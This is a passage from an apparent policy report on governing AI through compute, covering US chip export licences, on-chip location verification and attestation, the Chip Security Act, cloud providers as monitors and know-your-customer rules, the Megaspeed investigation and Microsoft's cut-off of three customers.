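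A licence could create that reason by making access conditional. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the H200 decision as a sign that Washington was willing to replace strict exclusion with "managed access". The January 2026 rule shows how much BIS can require. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay American orders and that, for the product in question, it will ship no more than half as much processing power there as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment. BIS also receives a description of the buyer's security measures and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

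One of the conditions covers trained models. A buyer that rents out the chips may transfer weights trained on them only to parties named in the application, unless BIS agrees otherwise. The rule also bars military users from remotely accessing algorithms trained on the chips. But these conditions govern who gets a model and for what purpose, so a company with a licence could train a chatbot with no safeguards and offer it to any permitted customer.

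The laboratory test works for chips because one sample is a good guide to the rest of the batch. A similar test would be less reliable for models, because a model that passes a safety test can behave differently days later if its developer retrains it. By then the chips are in the buyer's data centre, and BIS can only threaten to withhold the next shipment.

The closest thing to a condition on conduct is an agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the state. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, it announced that the two companies had drawn up a binding agreement, in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, to ensure the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI" (Microsoft, 2024). The companies also committed to comply with laws on "responsible AI".

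Microsoft's UAE deal might have covered how models behave, but the companies negotiated its terms in private. The Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). The terms that became public concerned security. The export licence Microsoft obtained later that year restricted who could enter or use the data centre, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

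The Trump administration's first big Gulf approvals followed the same pattern. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two months later the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) still called for the department to publish them. Officials reportedly also pressed the UAE to deliver its promised investment before they authorised the sales.

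In July 2026, BIS exempted the UAE government and selected companies from licence requirements for advanced chips. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), two Emirati AI companies keep this status only if they "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Otherwise they must apply again. The rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves.

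Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the change also removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits had come through the licences. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. The article's phrase "near-unfettered access" slightly overstates the change, since general bans on military and weapons uses still apply. But the article is right on its main point, that a condition that exists only in a licence disappears when the government stops requiring one.

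No published licence or government-to-government chip deal clearly requires a model to refuse anything. The US government has asked for investment, changes of ownership, protection against diversion of the chips and a share of the revenue. A secret term on model behaviour is possible, but it would do little to reassure anyone who couldn't read it.

### Whether the controls buy time for safety

The safety argument for controls concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and doesn't depend on controls directly changing Chinese models. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that this process could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If it is also dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down too. A large lead in compute would then give American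 developers time for safety work without losing their lead.

The best evidence for this view is the shortage. Even The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, which criticises the policy, accepts that the controls have gained time. But no chip licence obliges an American developer to use that time for safety, and the developer could use the same lead to build more powerful models sooner.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls have backfired. Chinese models have moved closer to the American frontier during three years of restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that scarcity pushed China to build cheaper models on a self-sufficient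 stack and give them away. If so, the controls have made model behaviour harder to govern, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

OpenRouter's figures are weak evidence for such a large claim. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, and many of them are probably looking for low prices. Chinese developers may also have caught up through better algorithms or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They might have caught up sooner without the controls.

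Jensen Huang's alternative was to keep selling, so that Chinese developers would go on depending on American chips. It is hard to believe this would have worked, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200 even though it was better than any chip they could get at home. A government willing to do that had already decided against dependence, and more American sales would probably have filled a temporary gap without changing its plans.

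The value of export restrictions depends heavily on how soon AI becomes transformative. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by the law and economics think tank ICLE, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI has some large effect in the short term. Critics argue that strict enforcement turns slow growth in Chinese chip production into fast growth. If they are entirely right, then on Rhodium Group's figures the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either strict enforcement or the transactional approach. But in 2027 it would be 12 times under strict enforcement, compared with 7 times under the transactional approach. That larger early lead is worth a lot if the dangerous period comes in the next two years, and very little if it comes in the 2030s.

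## Controls built into the chip

BIS relies on tips, trade data and occasional inspections abroad to find smuggled chips. Some engineers and members of Congress want the chip itself to provide evidence of smuggling. Others have proposed chips that a government could slow down or stop years after the sale.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms of this kind by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" looks plausible but has no working prototype. The table lists the main types, starting with those that give the least power over a chip. It combines Ansari's April 2026 ratings with what Nvidia had released by December.

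| Mechanism | What the chip must contain | What it reports or does | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A secret key, and firmware that answers signals | Shows that it is within some distance of a server | In use on some Nvidia chips; tamper-resistant versions require R&D |
| Attestation | A secret key, and a way to measure its own software | Signs a record of its firmware or of the work it ran | Firmware: in use. Workload: requires R&D |
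| Metering | Counters that the owner can't alter | Reports how much computation it has done | Ordinary counters exist; secure ones require R&D |
| Expiring licences | A licence checker and an allowance that runs down | Slows or stops unless someone renews the licence | Near-term in a weak form; secure versions require R&D |
| Remote disabling | Circuits that can shut off essential parts | Stops on command, or when it can't confirm its location | Only proposed |

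### Finding a chip by the speed of light

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips, because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed measuring delay instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks both the signature and the time taken. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

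*maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Singapore, where there is a landmark. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal in fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 milliseconds allows 3,000 km, so the chip could be in either city. A cautious regulator might assume the signal travels at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. A 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 km, still far short of Shenzhen.

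The chip's owner can make it look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer, because nobody can shorten the time the signal needs to travel. Roundabout cables and the time the chip takes to sign the number also make it look farther away, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that a suspiciously wide range of possible locations could alert regulators to tampering. Network congestion could also produce a wide range, so a slow reply is a reason to inspect the chip but doesn't prove smuggling.

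The method is also weaker near borders. Nanning, in southern China, is a little over 300 km from Hanoi, so a 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't show which country the chip was in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

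All of this depends on the key staying secret. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. That computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature, unless it has a copy of the key. Then it can sign the number itself and reply almost at once, and the landmark can't distinguish its reply from the chip's. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very hard to remove. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to repeat the theft for each one, but a firmware flaw that leaked keys could expose a whole generation of chips.

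IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software alone could verify a chip's location fairly cheaply. Ansari cites a cost of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. A later IAPS estimate, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in this year's American smuggling case.

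CSET compared delay checks with alternatives including GPS, video inspections and inventory software. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only delay checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. Delay checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

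A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what software it is running. Nvidia offers it through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of chips. Software on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's firmware, and the chip signs them. A service at Nvidia then compares the measurements with those expected from genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand. A pass means nobody has altered the firmware, but the firmware could still have flaws.

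Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor the older H100 and H200 but can't attest to their firmware, although the H100 has a built-in key and checks its firmware's signature when it starts.

The service also uses communication delays to estimate where a chip is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Wccftech reported that installing it was voluntary at first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to a company that refuses.

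Nvidia's fleet intelligence service monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Stanford HAI's figures imply that the world's Nvidia chips have the computing power of more than 10 million H100s. Even if each monitored chip were as fast as four H100s, the service would cover only about 4% of that total.

Attesting to a workload is much harder. The chip would have to run the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. A developer could then prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had stayed below a limit on training compute, without revealing the model. Ansari found that existing versions on AI chips couldn't yet cover work spread over several chips, and training a leading model takes thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly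 broken into SGX, a similar feature of Intel's ordinary processors.

### Metering, licences and off-switches

Metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who can get into the firmware can access them. Ansari thinks they would be adequate for regulating cooperative companies but would be the weakest option against anyone trying to cheat.

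An inspector could also learn little about a training run from one chip's count. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach that total after 10²¹ operations on each, so an inspector would have to work out which chips had taken part in the same run and add up their counts. A developer could also stay below the limit by fine-tuning or distilling an existing model.

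Petrie and colleagues have proposed a sturdier design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and all data entering or leaving. Breaking the seal wipes the secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The second processor could add up operations across many chips without counting any twice, and could record which data a developer used for training. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

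According to an estimate cited by Ansari, metering hardware of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If chip companies started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then the United States and its allies may have lost some of the control over chipmaking that would let them impose such a design. Anyone who expects dangerous AI before 2030 has to rely mostly on controls that a firmware update can add to existing chips.

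An expiring licence could reuse some of the same circuits. In another of Petrie's designs, the chip generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the chip checks the signature against a key hardwired into it. A valid signature gives the chip a new allowance of computation, which runs down as the chip works. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

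Petrie would put thousands of these checkers on each chip, each controlling a different essential part, so that disabling a few would achieve nothing. Each checker needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent. Their weakness is that they are spread across the chip's surface without a sealed enclosure around them.

RAND, a research institute, has described a control called offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel has used a similar method to sell extra features on its processors. No AI chip has a licence of this kind that could withstand a determined government's attempts to bypass it.

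Expiring licences would give a government much more leverage than export licences do. Suppose the US government decides to cut off a cloud company that has 100,000 chips. Withholding new shipments would leave the company with all 100,000 working, while letting their offline licences lapse would leave it with the computing power of 1,000. Disconnecting the chips from the internet wouldn't help the company, because they need a renewal to keep working.

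The same feature makes mistakes damaging. A long failure at the licensing authority would slow down the chips of customers who had done nothing wrong. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and the authority couldn't replace the matching key on chips already sold.

With remote disabling, an authority could stop a chip without waiting for a licence to run out. It might send a command, or the chip might shut down when it can't confirm that it is in an approved region. A command can't reach a chip that is offline, which is one reason for designs in which the chip stops unless it receives permission. iPhone owners accept remote disabling as protection against theft, but they choose when to use it. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off. Petrie and colleagues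 suggest requiring the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would operate.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives within days. The Act covers the same classes of advanced chip as the export controls, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

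The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce can choose software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits. It must also write a rule requiring that its Bureau of Industry and Security be told when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might follow in about four years, but Commerce doesn't have to require them.

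Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. That is a serious weakness if Commerce relies on audits. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent the same kind of evasion. Transformer notes that the Act doesn't require kill switches.

The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, joined a letter calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

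Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says that Nvidia's own staff disagreed and told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds. It can hardly call tracking infeasible while requiring its own customers to do it, though its service doesn't cover other companies' chips and a skilled government might still deceive it.

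Jensen Huang has also changed his public position on chip smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive in late November 2026, and on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop it alone.

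The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to it. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress still has to pass the bill.

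### Beijing's suspicion of backdoors

On July 31, 2025, shortly after the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. Transformer linked China's concern to the Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would be a bad idea.

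Delay checks don't need either, and they don't give a landmark access to a chip's data, so the Act wouldn't by itself create the danger that Beijing described. But Nvidia can't easily prove to a hostile government that something is absent from a chip with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia also issues the firmware, so even a truthful denial covers only what the chip does today. The company worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips whether or not the suspicions are correct. A law that required remote disabling would confirm those suspicions.

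### What a chip can measure about a model

Metering shows how much computation a chip has done, and other signals can suggest what kind. Ansari describes classifiers that used measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their training as other work.

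Fleet Intelligence collects several of the same measurements. Supporters of location checks say that the checks would reveal nothing about what a customer is doing. That is true if a check involves only a signal and a reply, but not if a service like this one also records how hard each chip is working. Nvidia, however, presents this recording as a way to find faults and idle machines.

None of these measurements shows whether a model is safe, because the arithmetic looks the same whether it is or not. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares Ansari's hardware mechanisms with 20 ways to govern models during inference. Twelve of the 20 have a close counterpart in hardware, including identity checks on customers and the classification of workloads. Seven have none, and the remaining one works too differently for a simple match.

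Workload attestation could bear more directly on model behaviour. In the notation used earlier, an answer depends on the weights *w*, the system prompt *s*, the filters *F* and the user's request *x*. A secure enough chip could sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of *w*, *s* and *F*, proving that a provider was running the exact combination that had passed a safety test. A regulator could then require that combination, which would be as definite a demand as the list of banks that SWIFT had to disconnect. A FlexHEG might enforce it by blocking anything else.

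The chip would still only be matching hashes, and someone else would have to decide which combinations were safe. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so even harmless updates would need approval. Because users can request anything, an approved model could still give dangerous help in response to a jailbreak the testers hadn't tried.

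## Cloud: providers as monitors and gatekeepers

A customer who rents an AI chip from a cloud provider never takes possession of it, so they can't resell or hide it as a buyer could, and the provider can end the rental in minutes. Cloud companies are therefore better placed than BIS to notice and stop misuse of compute, at least in the data centres they run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud companies for this, much as they use banks to catch money launderers.

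### What a provider can see

Providers already collect a lot of information about their customers, mostly to bill them accurately and keep the machines running. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' survey of large and small providers.

| Information | What it can show | How a customer might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address, times of access | Who the customer is | False details or a front company |
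| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Almost impossible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or inference | By changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are (only some providers collect this) | The same, in more detail | In the same way |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the model is and does | No need to: providers normally can't inspect it |

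The second row is more useful than it looks. A provider can estimate the size of a training run as

*operations = chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × seconds*

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H200s for 90 days. Each can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Even if the provider doesn't know what percentage the run achieves, it can calculate a ceiling of 7.7 × 10²⁵ from the bill alone. For most customers the ceiling is far below the threshold, so no further checks are necessary.

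Large training runs also have a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data with each other in a regular way, but send little to the internet. A model answering users continually exchanges data with them. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell the two apart at large scale, though they listed deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem.

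These patterns, like the measurements a chip can make, don't show how a model behaves. To learn that, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which its contracts and security design usually prevent. Confidential computing, which uses the sealed-off areas on a chip described earlier, might one day let customers prove more about a model without showing their data.

### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

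Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers, of which security is the least controversial. Providers guard the buildings, update firmware and keep customers' work separate, and a developer that rents machines depends on this to protect its model weights. Heim and colleagues judged that good providers could stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a determined state.

Providers also keep most of the necessary records already. After an accident or an attack, these records could show who had been running what, and when. Providers could store them and give them to the government only when a warrant or a regulation required it.

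Verification requires more of the provider, because it has to check what customers claim. A developer might tell a regulator that it trained several small models rather than one large model that it would have had to report. The provider could compare this claim with how many chips worked together and how long each job ran. If the claim didn't match the usage, the provider could ask the developer to explain or refer the case to the regulator.

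A provider would enforce the rules by restricting a customer's access. It could refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer showed that it had notified the government, or it could close the account. Providers close accounts routinely, but they can't single out one dangerous model in a customer's work unless they can see it. Closing an account may therefore shut down a hospital's booking system along with the model that broke the rules.

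A developer could also split its work among providers. If the customer with 10,000 chips rented 2,500 from each of four providers, each provider would see a run of about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that regulators can add up the figures. In the meantime, there is some protection against splitting because training across several companies' data centres is slower and more awkward.

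The harder problem is that many of the most important customers aren't independent of their cloud providers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute. That would close a legal loophole, but a company's reports on itself are a poor substitute for reports from an independent provider.

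### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer scheme requires a business to identify its customers and whoever ultimately owns or controls them. Banks have done this for decades. For cloud computing, the checks could be thorough without burdening everyone, because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the checks banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

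In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The reporting requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. An order on identifying foreign cloud customers, which Trump had signed in 2021, remained in force.

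BIS has since imposed narrower duties through export controls. Its January 2026 rule on H200s requires the Chinese buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. BIS had earlier warned cloud providers in its *AI Diffusion Rule* about helping certain foreign companies train controlled models, but it never enforced that rule. Neither measure covers domestic customers, whom Heim and colleagues also wanted to include.

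### Megaspeed and the rental loophole

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips over a network that they couldn't buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese-owned data centres abroad, a requirement BIS repeated in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

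Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Under BIS's old interpretation, renting out computing power this way was not an offence in itself. Investigators have been examining whether chips went to China and what people told the authorities about the company.

The US and Singaporean governments have confirmed the main steps of their investigations into Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department opened its case in 2024, and Singapore began its own in February 2025. In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. *Trump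 Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports Megaspeed's statement that Huang left the company in August 2025.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The government has barred her from returning. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

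The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remains unproven. In November 2026 the American departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Several newspapers have also reported official suspicions that she was spying for Beijing. Reuters couldn't verify these, Beijing rejects them, and Singapore says its investigation of her was unrelated to espionage.

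Even on the confirmed facts, the government was slow to use its leverage. Nvidia stopped selling about a month after the request for records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the exports. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

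### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted against the rental loophole on November 16, days after the Megaspeed affair became a scandal. Its rule took effect on November 19 without the usual prior notice and comment period, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

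Its main provision requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country to get a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as through an intermediary. BIS will review applications case by case.

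A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, the performance measure that BIS uses for single chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked whole. It is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations on the assumptions used above. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those leading developers use for training. It might still miss a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

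If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Their chips will keep working if they refuse, so the threat matters most to operators that plan to buy more.

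The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor installs the same chips in the same country, which strengthens the American companies' hold on this layer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS didn't publish its evidence on each country.

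Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must all carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries. Foundries and packaging companies also have fewer ways to show that a chip made for a designer in a restricted country isn't a controlled AI chip. In practice, governments must also act against evasion, because the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate it and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

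Chinese companies may still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, but this exemption will be difficult to police. A provider that can't inspect the code must rely mostly on usage patterns and the customer's word to judge whether the chips are being used for recommendations or to train a language model.

Like the chip licences before it, the rule sets no requirements for how a model behaves. BIS reviews these licence applications individually, so it could attach such a requirement, but the stated purpose is to keep computing power from foreign rivals.

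The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to remote access itself. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. The House passed it in January 2026, as it had passed an earlier version in 2024, but it had not become law by mid-November. The bill still matters after the new rule because the rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. The rule appears not to cover chips that an American company installs in Virginia and rents to a customer in Shanghai. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it.

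### Whose orders a provider has to obey

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can require an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. Testimony like this has encouraged European plans for clouds outside American control.

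Other governments can also obtain some data from the same cloud providers. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let them send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American providers. An EU regulation that applies from August 2026 lets authorities in one member state demand electronic evidence from a provider that serves the EU, wherever it stores the data. If the customer has encrypted the data and kept the only key, the provider cannot hand over a readable copy.

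These laws concern information, whereas sanctions can require a provider to withdraw its service. An American company with offices in Europe has to consider European sanctions as well as its own government's. Microsoft faced both in 2025, and it also chose to cut off one customer without being required to.

### Three customers that Microsoft cut off

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. Trump responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions generally prohibit American companies from serving him. The US government wanted the court to drop its cases against Israelis and Americans. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

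What Microsoft did is in dispute. The company says it never stopped or suspended services to the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". This leaves open whether Microsoft closed the account or the court removed him to protect everyone else's access. It is also unclear exactly when he was disconnected, and therefore how quickly it happened. The court's judges still rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrants in July 2025, and in October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

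Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost its service much faster. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, which the EU sanctioned on July 18, 2025 to reduce Russia's oil income. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service by July 30. Nayara kept refining Russian crude and relied on it more that summer as other suppliers stopped selling to the company.

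In the third case, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on August 6, 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on September 25 it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services of a unit in Israel's defence ministry. It continued to supply other services, including cybersecurity.

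Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. This is close to what Heim and colleagues had in mind, but Microsoft also needed the journalists' reporting to know what to look for. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the terms.

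The unit had apparently moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. *The Guardian* reported that the data left the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

### Whether conduct changed

In all three cases, it is much easier to find evidence that the customer changed supplier than that it changed its conduct. Part of the reason is that two of the customers had no realistic way to comply. Khan couldn't withdraw warrants that judges had issued, and Nayara couldn't replace its largest shareholder in four days. In terms of the compliance condition, they would have lost service whatever they did. Only the Israeli unit could have kept its service by stopping a specific activity, and it could apparently move to another supplier.

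These three cases all made headlines, so they are also a biased sample. Newspapers are unlikely to report a case in which a provider quietly warns a customer and the customer stops.

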